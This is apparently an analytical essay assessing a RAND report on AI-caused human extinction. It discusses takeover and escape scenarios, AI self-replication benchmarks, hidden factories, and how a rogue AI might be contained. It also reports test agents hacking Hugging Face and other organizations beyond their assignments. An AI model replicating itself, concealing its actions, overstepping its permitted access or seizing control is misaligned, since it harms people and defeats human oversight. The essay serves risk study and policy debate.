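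Waste heat provides a simple example. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 0.04 watts per square meter, which is too little to matter much. An AI that kept building factories and computers might use far more. To match the 26 watts per square meter that would eventually warm the planet by about 20°C, it would have to use about 670 times as much energy as people do now. At 2 percent growth a year that would take around 330 years, but at 10 percent it would take less than 70. (The energy would have to come from something like nuclear fusion, because solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.)

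This AI does not aim to kill anyone, and it does not need to hide if people have already lost the power to stop it. If such a system is possible, then neither the objective nor concealment is necessary, contrary to the claim.

RAND's report has a partial answer, which is that nobody could release enough greenhouse gas by accident because they would have to hide the work from observers. This argument works well if observers can act on what they see, but not if they can't stop the AI or if it hides its factories for some other reason, such as to avoid taxes or regulation.

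The claim could also hold if an AI that runs factories it knows will kill everyone counts as having "set an objective" of extinction. The condition would then require only that the AI do something it expects to kill everyone, so it would not help an inspector searching for hostile intentions.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI might kill "all or almost all humans". Because it includes "almost all", some of its scenarios might not count as extinction for RAND. The case of the indifferent AI would meet either definition, since the planet would be too hot for anyone to survive.

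**An AI keeps some people alive to maintain it.** Suppose an AI can't yet run its own power stations, so it spares the engineers until it has built robots to replace them, then kills them. The AI lacks one of the four capabilities when it starts, yet it succeeds. Vermeer could fairly reply that the AI has all four by the time it needs them. The claim holds on that reading, but it no longer shows that we are safe today, because an AI that depends on people now might still begin a plan that it could finish only later.

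In a harder case, the AI keeps 500 engineers, prevents them from having children, and never builds the robots. Five hundred people couldn't manufacture computer chips, but with a warehouse full of spare parts they might keep a modest data center running for the rest of their lives. By Vermeer's standard, 500 people are too few to revive the species, so humanity would already be beyond recovery even though the AI had never operated without human help. This case is a counterexample to the claim, although the AI would already have to rule the survivors, which is most of the difficulty.

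People and machines can also substitute for each other. An AI could deceive a president into ordering a nuclear attack without controlling any missiles itself, while one with a loyal army of robots would have little need to persuade anyone. An AI without robots could pay people instead, perhaps with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, as *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* suggests.

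It seems better to treat the four capabilities as jobs that someone or something usually has to do for a plot to succeed. Asking who might do each job is useful and would have identified the cultist. But the absence of one capability from one AI system does not prove safety.

### Why having all four would not be enough

An AI with all four capabilities could still fail. Perfect control over the world's missiles, for example, would give it only the existing warheads, which RAND thought were too few to cause extinction. An AI that could persuade most people might still be caught by someone it failed to persuade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related distinction by treating intelligence, resources and coordination separately. An AI could have an excellent plan for a chemical factory and still lack raw materials such as fluorspar.

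The chance of an AI having all four capabilities depends on how closely they are linked. If each has a 10 percent chance of appearing this century, and they are independent, the chance of getting all four is one in 10,000. But they probably aren't independent. A system good enough at planning and programming to break into a chemical plant would probably also be good at covering its tracks, and it could help design better robots. In the extreme case, where one general improvement brings all four, the chance is 10 percent. We can't tell from the list alone which figure is closer to the truth.

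Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". He noted that developers were already trying to make AI more autonomous and had observed systems capable of scheming and deception. He wrote this in May 2025, and AI systems have changed a good deal since.

### The objective: harmful acts without a wish to harm

People have already tried to give an AI the objective of causing human extinction. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, a program that ran one of OpenAI's models in a loop, and told it to destroy humanity. It did little more than look up powerful weapons on the internet and post threats on Twitter, but it showed that a user can give an AI this goal in one sentence. Developers now train their models to refuse such requests, though someone with a copy of a model's internal parameters can often remove that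 training.

There's little sign that AI systems have adopted the goal of causing human extinction on their own. Axios reported in September 2026 that experts generally agree ChatGPT, Claude and Grok aren't plotting to end the world.

Researchers have instead seen systems do serious damage in pursuit of something trivial. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that August that around 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

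The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar in a simulation, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

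None of these incidents came close to causing extinction, and a test of hacking ability encourages hacking. But they support the worry about indifferent AI more than the worry about malicious AI. If RAND's first condition requires an AI that wants people dead, these incidents don't count as progress toward it, though they should make us less confident that an AI would have to want people dead to kill them.

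### Access to machinery: networks, factories and robots

AI agents have also broken into organizations other than Hugging Face. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured security tests, with the earliest cases in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

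Cyber-physical systems are harder to exploit than computer networks, because an intruder has to understand the machinery as well as the software, and many plants have mechanical safety devices that computer commands can't override. Human hackers have still managed it. The Stuxnet worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and in December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Both operations took skilled teams months or years to prepare, and AI will probably shorten that preparation time.

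An intruder who breaks into a factory controls only what the factory can already do. That may be enough to cause a blackout or an explosion, but existing factories make far too little gas for the greenhouse gas scenario. Somebody would have to build new ones, so the AI would need money, permits and construction workers much more than access to existing factories.

Robots would give an AI more general access to the physical world. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. They count self-driving cars, drones and household machines as robots, as well as humanoids. They describe a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach that would endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. They add that if robots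 had already taken over most repair work, there might not be enough trained people to fix the damage.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. In RAND's scenario, AI had gained control of robots, drones, and systems that supply water and power. Participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written in advance.

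Today's robots are much more limited than the hypothetical ones in both studies. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most are arms fixed to a factory floor that repeat a few movements. In November 2025 the American company Figure said that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 11 months. This was real work, but it was a single job in a building designed for it, with engineers nearby.

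Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that "many problems remain to be solved" before general AI models for robots become practical, though they think a generally capable robot is plausible in the near future. These problems matter more for maintaining an AI's own infrastructure than for attacking somebody else's, because maintenance is much harder to automate. A reader who commented on the Existential Risk Observatory's essay argued that drones are probably already good enough to help spread a disease. That may be right, but a drone can't replace a transformer or unclog a cooling pipe.

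### Persuasion is ahead of concealment

The strongest recent evidence concerns persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The paper is a preprint, so other scientists may not yet have reviewed it.

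*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study also led by Hackenburg, suggests how this works. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked about political issues with one of 19 models. The models persuaded best when they packed their replies with facts and evidence. But the methods that made them more persuasive, including training, also tended to make their claims less accurate, even though nobody had designed the models to deceive.

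Helping with a secret project for years is very different from making a donation, which is one small decision that most people would approve of. A chemical engineer helping to fill thousands of unexplained tanks has a long time to become suspicious, and colleagues to talk to. But a boring explanation for the tanks might be enough if a few senior people accepted it.

Concealment looks weaker, as far as anyone can tell. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in three days after it ended, and OpenAI took four more days to work out that its own agents were the likely attackers. The earliest of Anthropic's three breaches did not become public for over three months. These delays are long compared with the minutes leaders would have to decide how to respond to a false missile warning, but very short compared with the decades of secrecy the gas scenario would require.

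This evidence is biased because we know only about the incidents that somebody discovered. Several months without a reported incident could mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed. The agents in these cases also weren't trying very hard to stay hidden for years, so we can't infer much from their failure about an AI that was trying hard to.

An extinction project would also require much longer plans than current systems have shown they can carry out. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was under four minutes. Sixteen hours is far shorter than a fifty-year manufacturing program, but models have improved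 so fast that the current figure is a poor guide to the next decade.

### Surviving as software and surviving as a machine

An AI could survive an attempt to turn it off by copying itself to other computers. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the skills this requires with 86 tasks in 20 groups. A model has to obtain money and computing power, copy its own parameters, install itself on new machines and stay there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time in 15 of the 20 groups when allowed ten attempts at each task. The models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. None posed a credible threat of replicating itself in the real world.

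The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows success rates on its replication tests rising from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. The tests covered separate tasks in controlled settings, so these rates don't measure how close a model is to escaping. A real escape requires every step to work, possibly while someone is trying to prevent it.

Copying itself also wouldn't keep an AI supplied with electricity. Ten thousand copies in data centers around the world would be very hard for people to delete, but all of them would stop if the power stations did. RAND's requirement is about keeping the machines running, which gets much less attention than avoiding deletion. For example, Axios lists what AI would have to improve before it could cause a catastrophe: long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting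 shutdown. The list doesn't include power or repairs. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure. RAND's report is a useful exception, but it came out after they collected the papers in September 2024.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides data for a rough estimate of how long the machines could last without repair. During 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and traced about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required significant human intervention. At that rate, if every hardware fault destroyed one chip and nobody replaced any, half the chips would be gone after about five years and nine-tenths after about 17. The real decline would be slower, because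 many faults disappear after a restart.

So power would fail before the chips did. Data centers usually keep enough fuel to run their backup generators for a few days, and a national grid without operators would probably fail within days or weeks. A large modern data center can use hundreds of megawatts, far more than a few rooftop solar panels could supply.

A server with eight advanced chips uses only about 10 kilowatts. Batteries and roughly 250 square meters of solar panels, about the area of a tennis court, could run it in a sunny place. An AI that prepared might therefore keep a few copies of itself running for years after people stopped maintaining the grid. It couldn't do much with them without working robots, which would need spare parts.

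Permanent self-sufficiency is a far larger task. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Chip factories are already highly automated, with robots carrying silicon between machines, but people still have to repair the equipment, make the chemicals, mine the metals and drive the trucks. No country can do all of this by itself, and a group of robots would be even less able to.

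But an AI trying to cause human extinction wouldn't necessarily need to make new chips. It would only need to keep running until there were too few survivors to recover, which might take a decade or two. A large enough stockpile of chips, batteries and robot parts could last that long. RAND is probably right that losing its maintainers would stop any AI that exists now. Whether it would stop a future AI depends on how much that AI could stockpile before anyone became suspicious.

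## Loss of control, combined attacks and the time left to respond

RAND's report assesses nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases one at a time, but it includes the caveat, quoted by The Sociable, that a capable adversary "might choose to employ multiple methods together". An AI might also take power first and kill people later, or people might gradually give up their power without any attack. In any of these cases, judging the danger by how hard it is to kill everyone in one attack with one method would understate it.

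### Using several methods at once

In the report's example of a combined attack, a pathogen might not have to stay more than 99 percent lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the population centers that survived it.

If a pandemic killed everyone except the 1 percent of people it didn't reach, 82 million would survive. An AI that controlled all of the world's nuclear warheads, about 12,000, would have enough to hit every settlement if the survivors all lived in towns of 10,000, since there would be 8,200 towns. But if they lived in villages of 1,000, there would be 82,000 villages, and the AI could hit only a small share of them. It would also have to locate the survivors and have working missiles after most of the crews had died.

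The survivors of an attack wouldn't be a random sample of the population. A fishing village on a remote island, for example, might escape both a plague and bombs because it is far from everything. Multiplying the survival rates of combined attacks can therefore be misleading. If three methods each spared a random 1 percent of people, all three together would spare one person in a million, or about 8,200 people, which is close to the minimum viable population. An attacker who used two methods at the same time would probably kill fewer people than this kind of multiplication suggests, while one who saved the second method for the survivors of the first could kill more.

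The methods can also interfere with each other. A nuclear war would ground many of the flights that spread a disease around the world, and a pandemic would leave the factories that make greenhouse gases without workers. Soot from the war would cool the planet while the gases warmed it, so the two effects would partly cancel out for the first several years.

The death rates from famine and disease can't simply be multiplied together either. In the worst nuclear winter that Xia and colleagues simulated, crops produced about a tenth of their normal calories, which would starve most of eight billion people. But if a disease had already killed 99 percent of them, that harvest would provide about ten times the normal calories per person, as long as the survivors could still farm and lived where crops still grew.

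The most dangerous combination is probably one where the second method reaches the people the first one missed. Heat would reach communities that had isolated themselves from a disease, and it might take less greenhouse gas to kill a small population without industry than to kill everyone at once. But the AI would have to make the gas before the pandemic shut down the factories, so it would still have to manufacture an enormous quantity in secret.

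Combined attacks matter most for the nuclear finding. Existing warheads may be too few to kill everyone on their own but enough to destroy many of the places where people had survived another catastrophe.

The report also acknowledges that an attack could fall short of extinction and leave weakened survivors exposed to later disasters. In an invented example, 5,000 survivors face a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that an epidemic or a run of failed harvests kills them all. If their numbers grow by 1 percent a year, they need about 530 years to reach a million and have a 59 percent chance of getting there. At 2 percent growth, they need about 270 years and the chance rises to 77 percent. The real odds should be better, because the yearly risk would fall as the population grew and spread out, but even a viable population could still die out centuries after the attack.

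### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory criticized the RAND report in June 2025. Its main objection was that the report overlooked how people and groups usually take power.

The Observatory argues from history that conquerors win by breaking their opponents' ability and will to resist, and that they seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. By its figures, the bombing killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or about one in 7,800, and the country then surrendered because its people saw no point in fighting on.

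The next premise is that an AI could win in the same way, by showing enough strength to make resistance look hopeless. It might also use propaganda to make people less willing to resist. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a later essay from the same critics, describes an AI that kills 1 percent of humanity, about 82 million people, and frightens the rest into submission.

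The Observatory argues that an AI in control of humanity could cause extinction by any means and at any speed, because people would probably never regain control. The group concludes that to cause extinction, an AI would only have to be capable of taking control, which is much easier than killing everyone in a single attack.

The premise about conquest is true, but the Rotterdam example makes conquest look easier than it is. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands, and the fighting had killed thousands of people besides those who died in the bombing. Britain, which Germany had not invaded, did not surrender during the Blitz, although German bombs killed about 43,000 civilians there, or roughly one person in 1,100. After the Dutch surrender, Germany relied on soldiers, police and Dutch officials to run the country, and an AI would need people or robots to do the same jobs. A small number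 of deaths can end a war that the attacker is already winning, but the example doesn't show how an AI would get into that position.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend. A program that escapes from a test environment meets this definition even if it has no power over people. The Observatory's argument depends on an AI ruling humanity, so evidence that an AI has escaped its developers' control supports only a small part of that argument.

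If an AI ruled humanity, many of the obstacles RAND identified would disappear. It could order factories to make greenhouse gases without hiding them and have people build a larger nuclear arsenal. It could also stop communities from isolating themselves during a pandemic and keep engineers alive for as long as it needed them to maintain its machines.

It would still need a reason to kill everyone, and the Observatory itself says only that extinction could follow "if desired". The claim that the AI has unlimited time also depends on whether its rule is really permanent. Suppose that every year there is a chance *a* that it exterminates people and a chance *b* that people regain control. If both chances are small and stay the same, the probability that extinction comes first is:

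*a* / (*a* + *b*)

With a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extermination and a 0.4 percent yearly chance of recovery, extinction comes first 20 percent of the time, no matter how long the AI has. If people have no chance of recovering, extinction becomes nearly certain in the long run, even if the yearly chance of extermination is tiny. The Observatory's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that nobody could ever overthrow. Human dictatorships are a poor guide because dictators die and have foreign enemies, and an AI that ruled the world might have neither problem.

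### Did the critics change the question?

A reader who commented on the Observatory's essay pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could kill everyone, and that losing control to an AI wouldn't make nuclear weapons any more capable of doing so.

The first point is right if the Observatory means that losing control is itself the catastrophe, because RAND's authors had set that outcome aside. But the group also presents an AI taking control as a step toward killing everyone, and RAND's question was whether an AI could succeed in doing that. An AI that took power in 2040 and killed the last person in 2090 would have succeeded. The second point is right about existing warheads, but an AI in power could order more.

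The objection shows that RAND's phrase "immensely challenging" applies to an AI that attacks while people still govern themselves. Causing extinction would be much easier for an AI already in power. The objection leaves open whether an AI could take power and how hard that would be. The Observatory offers no worked scenario for a takeover, and RAND did not study one, so the disagreement is mostly about a step that neither has examined in detail.

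### Losing control without an attack

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their future even if no AI tried to take it. They called this "gradual disempowerment".

Their argument begins with why large institutions serve people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. People who are unhappy enough can strike, stop buying or refuse to cooperate, which gives institutions a reason to look after them even when the people in charge don't care. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less, and these actions put less pressure on them.

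Competition then makes it hard to turn back. A company that keeps people involved in decisions for their own sake may lose to a rival that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fall behind its neighbors. The effects also spread from one area to another. Companies that run mostly on AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment could change what people want from their governments. People might approve every step because each one makes life cheaper or more convenient.

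The last stage is the one that could lead to extinction. An economy that no longer needs people might use the land, energy and water they live on for something else, and people might no longer have the power to object.

One of the researchers behind this work, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless the world changes course. The researcher thinks humanity could then be disempowered and go extinct, either quickly, because of a rogue AI, or gradually, and that this could be "more likely than not". This is one person's judgement, and someone who has worked on the idea is likely to find it more convincing than most people would.

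Horses offer a rough comparison. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from around 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960 because tractors and cars had taken over their work. Nobody set out to get rid of them. Horses didn't die out, partly because people are fond of them. Unlike horses, people own property, can vote and can see what is happening to them.

The early steps of Kulveit's argument are therefore easier to believe than the last one. An AI economy would have to use or ruin nearly all the world's land to leave no viable group of people anywhere. It might do that by heating the planet, but it seems at least as likely that people would survive comfortably and decide nothing. RAND's question doesn't cover that outcome.

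However, if the last step can happen, gradual disempowerment, like the indifferent AI that overheats the planet, is a counterexample to the claim that extinction requires intent. There would also be no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

### Whether a slow threat leaves time to respond

RAND's authors found some reassurance in time. They argued that extinction threats would unfold slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

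This is most plausible for greenhouse gases, which would take decades to manufacture. A pandemic could spread around the world in weeks or months, but the AI might need years to find the communities that had isolated themselves. Nuclear missiles would arrive within tens of minutes, although the famine that followed would last for years.

Yet the time until the last death isn't the time people have to prevent it. A response works only if:

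time to detect the threat + time to decide and act < time until action no longer works

In the gas scenario, the deadline for responding is roughly the day of the release, because the gas stays in the air for centuries. Suppose an AI stockpiles gas for 50 years before releasing it, inspectors discover the stockpile in year 42, and governments need ten years to agree on a response and shut the factories. They would be two years late, even if the planet took another century to become uninhabitable. If an AI takes control of humanity, the deadline is the takeover, however slowly the AI kills people afterward.

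The ability to detect a loss of control is already weak. Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies don't agree on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs would be best. Companies mostly test and monitor their own models, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. People can also modify and run open-source models with hardly any oversight.

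Even when someone notices a problem, there is no clear threshold at which it becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger.

### Four rehearsals of a rogue AI crisis

The RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues called Robot Insurgency gives some idea of how officials might use the time they had. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting.

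In the first half, they learned that a huge cyberattack on robots, vehicles and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar reports came from around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. By then, investigators had established that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide, were taking over factories and would not communicate with anyone.

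The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought the United States needed to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government couldn't easily mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could have ruined the response a week later.

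Participants identified some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of military communications and isolating data centers the attacker might have reached. But they doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines, or even knew which ones to shut down first. Many belonged to private companies, and some came from abroad. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks officials would use to coordinate.

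They also disagreed about the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

Many participants concluded that if a rogue AI had spread this far, an effective response might be nearly impossible. That conclusion deserves some caution because the exercise's designers decided in advance how far the AI would spread in a week, so the exercise doesn't show whether a real AI could do that. It is better evidence about the government's readiness, since people with relevant experience kept asking for plans and tools they believed the government didn't have.

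### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Vermeer examined three of those tools in his November 2025 paper. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he said that people often suggest "wild options" for dealing with a rogue AI without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

He considered only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. The AI he had in mind closely resembles the one in the extinction report.

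A nuclear explosion high above the Earth sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings also weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centers may be well shielded.

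The pulse might therefore do more harm to power grids than to the AI's computers, and people need the grids too. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for an attack on them and strike back. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

**Shutting down the internet** would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. But engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and no government controls all of it. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organizations run most of its central servers, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would require disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks.

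A shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organize that work without the internet.

**Using other AI programs.** Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete its copies. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them for this purpose. A hunter that people control tightly may be too weak to win, and one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI. The hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

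Vermeer concludes that the existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably, even in combination, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential.

His paper doesn't refute the claim that people would have time to respond, because he deliberately chose a case in which time had nearly run out. He left out cutting the power to particular data centers and dividing networks into sections, and he says that countries that had planned together would have more options. People would have time for all of this if they discovered a threat early, but if they discovered it late, they would have only the options he studied, even if the threat had developed slowly.

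### Preparing in advance

Another, more hopeful RAND paper proposes that practical safeguards could protect important infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Examples include disconnecting systems from networks and requiring several people to approve a dangerous action.

Under the second idea, an AI with a 50 percent chance of persuading any one person would succeed about 3 percent of the time if five people had to agree independently. But people who see the same evidence don't judge independently. A forged warning that fools one officer may well fool all five, and the AI's chance would then stay close to 50 percent. The safeguard works best if the five get their information from different sources.

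*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* supports the general idea but points out that human attackers have already defeated some of the safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached computers that had no connection to the internet. The essay also argues that RAND's approach relies on AI improving slowly. Engineers would have to test and retest their defenses, which could take years, and a rapidly improving AI might not give them that long. This seems right, and it applies to the extinction report too. Even if an attack took decades, people would have to build most of their defenses before it began.

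### How close present systems are

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, concluded that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. The report was published in February 2026, and models have improved since then, but Axios still wrote in September that AI was "not there yet".

Between those two dates, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. They were acting outside human control in a way nobody had intended, so the incident meets Vermeer's definition of a loss-of-control event, but they didn't come close to gaining power over people. OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to its own agents, roughly as long as the imaginary officials in RAND's exercise had to wait. By then, the AI in the exercise had spread around the world.

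## The recommendations and the public case against halting AI

RAND's researchers recommended studying the risks of AI more broadly, making society more resilient to catastrophes, watching for the risk indicators and pursuing a research agenda. In Scientific American, Vermeer proposed more concrete steps: reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. He also argued against shutting AI down.

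### Measures that should pay off anyway

Vermeer chose steps that would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened extinction, since, in his words, we "don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". For example, disease surveillance that catches an engineered disease early would also catch a natural one. If the number of infected people doubles every three days, about a twenty-fifth as many people will be infected when an outbreak is found two weeks sooner.

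Potent greenhouse gases heat the planet no matter who releases them. Factories make roughly 10,000 metric tons of sulfur hexafluoride each year. If all of it escaped, it would trap as much heat over a century as 243 million tons of carbon dioxide, or about 0.6 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit in a year. Restricting these gases would therefore have a modest climate benefit, and it would also address the one scenario RAND called a true extinction threat.

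Vermeer called his three physical measures a "surefire way to lessen extinction risk". This is an odd claim about nuclear weapons, because his own team found that today's arsenals are too small to cause extinction. Cutting them would reduce that risk mainly if an AI combined them with another method, or if the cuts kept governments from building far larger arsenals later. The better reason to cut arsenals is that a nuclear war could kill billions of people even if it didn't cause extinction.

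He recommended AI safety research because the methods that reduce extinction risk should also reduce harms that are "less consequential but more certain to occur". For example, training a model not to deceive people would help against fraud as well as against a secret chemical program. People who disagree about extinction risk can therefore support funding the same research.

But choosing measures for their everyday benefits can leave out some of the most valuable ones. Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. One would save 1,000 people from ordinary AI accidents. The other has no everyday use but lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, which is worth 8,200 expected lives. A government that funds only projects with everyday benefits would choose the first. The Existential Risk Observatory similarly complains in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*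 that RAND accepts AI safety research "mostly if it would be good for other reasons anyway". In RAND's defense, nobody knows how to measure a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk, while a government can count the victims of ordinary accidents.

One critic of resilience, a researcher quoted by Imagining the Digital Future, says that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calls for an international ban. But food stores and well-prepared refuges might prevent extinction. If a pandemic would leave 1,000 survivors in one place without preparation and 10,000 with it, the preparation would prevent extinction by Vermeer's standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the ability to preserve and restore civilization as a safeguard separate from preventing a catastrophe, and notes that preparations for recovery begin before anything fails. Such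 preparations would help much less against an AI that already ruled, because it would control the food and the refuges.

Others at RAND have also argued for resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges national security leaders, whether optimistic or pessimistic about the technology, to be ready to adapt their plans.

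The Observatory calls RAND's approach to the nuclear dangers "wait and see" and considers it irresponsible. That's a little unfair to a report that recommends building resilience now. The criticism applies better to watching the indicators, because a warning helps only if somebody has decided what to do about it. If a model starts pursuing lethal goals in tests, its developer might withdraw it, or governments might stop the training of similar models everywhere. Since a halt is one possible response, it would be strange to watch for danger while ruling one out in all circumstances.

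### Vermeer's argument against a shutdown

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should avoid an action that might be disastrous until they have good evidence that it is safe. Vermeer asks whether it means we should shut AI down, and answers no. His argument has four steps:

1. People care a great deal about the benefits AI will probably bring.
2. Shutting AI down would mean giving up those benefits.
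3. Extinction caused by AI is possible but highly uncertain.
4. People shouldn't give up such large benefits to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe.

Many people do care about AI's benefits, but Vermeer draws too much from this when he writes that a shutdown "makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits". Caring about the benefits makes it reasonable to accept more risk, but not unlimited risk. Someone who badly wants to get to a daughter's wedding still has a good reason not to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

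Uncertainty about a risk does not make it small. A 0.1 percent chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. If someone thinks the true chance of extinction is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in ten, their overall estimate should be the average, about 5 percent, or 410 million expected deaths. The low figure hardly affects the result. They should be about as worried as someone confident that the chance is 5 percent.

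The benefits are also uncertain. Vermeer could reply that AI already helps people write software and do research, while no existing system could cause extinction. But many of the largest benefits people hope for, such as cures for major diseases, would probably come from much more capable systems, and those are the systems that worry people. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, rejects the comparison of AI with steam power and electricity because he thinks a superintelligent AI would pursue its own interests. He states this too confidently, since no such machine exists yet. But he is right that people can count on AI's benefits only if they can control it.

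*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. It doesn't specify the precautions, so Vermeer could accept most of it while disagreeing about how much to give up for them.

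That depends on the probability, and some people in the field give figures far above the 0 to 10 percent that Vermeer mentions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are personal estimates, and people alarmed enough to speak publicly aren't typical of the field. Williams's figure also supports a slowdown only to the extent that he thinks one would lower the risk.

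### What a delay would cost

The second step of Vermeer's argument is true of a permanent ban. A slowdown would only delay the benefits, although people who died during the delay would never receive them.

We can roughly compare the costs. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost about 6 million lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than:

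6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percent

The table shows how the result changes with the benefits.

| Share of yearly deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.007 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 percentage points |

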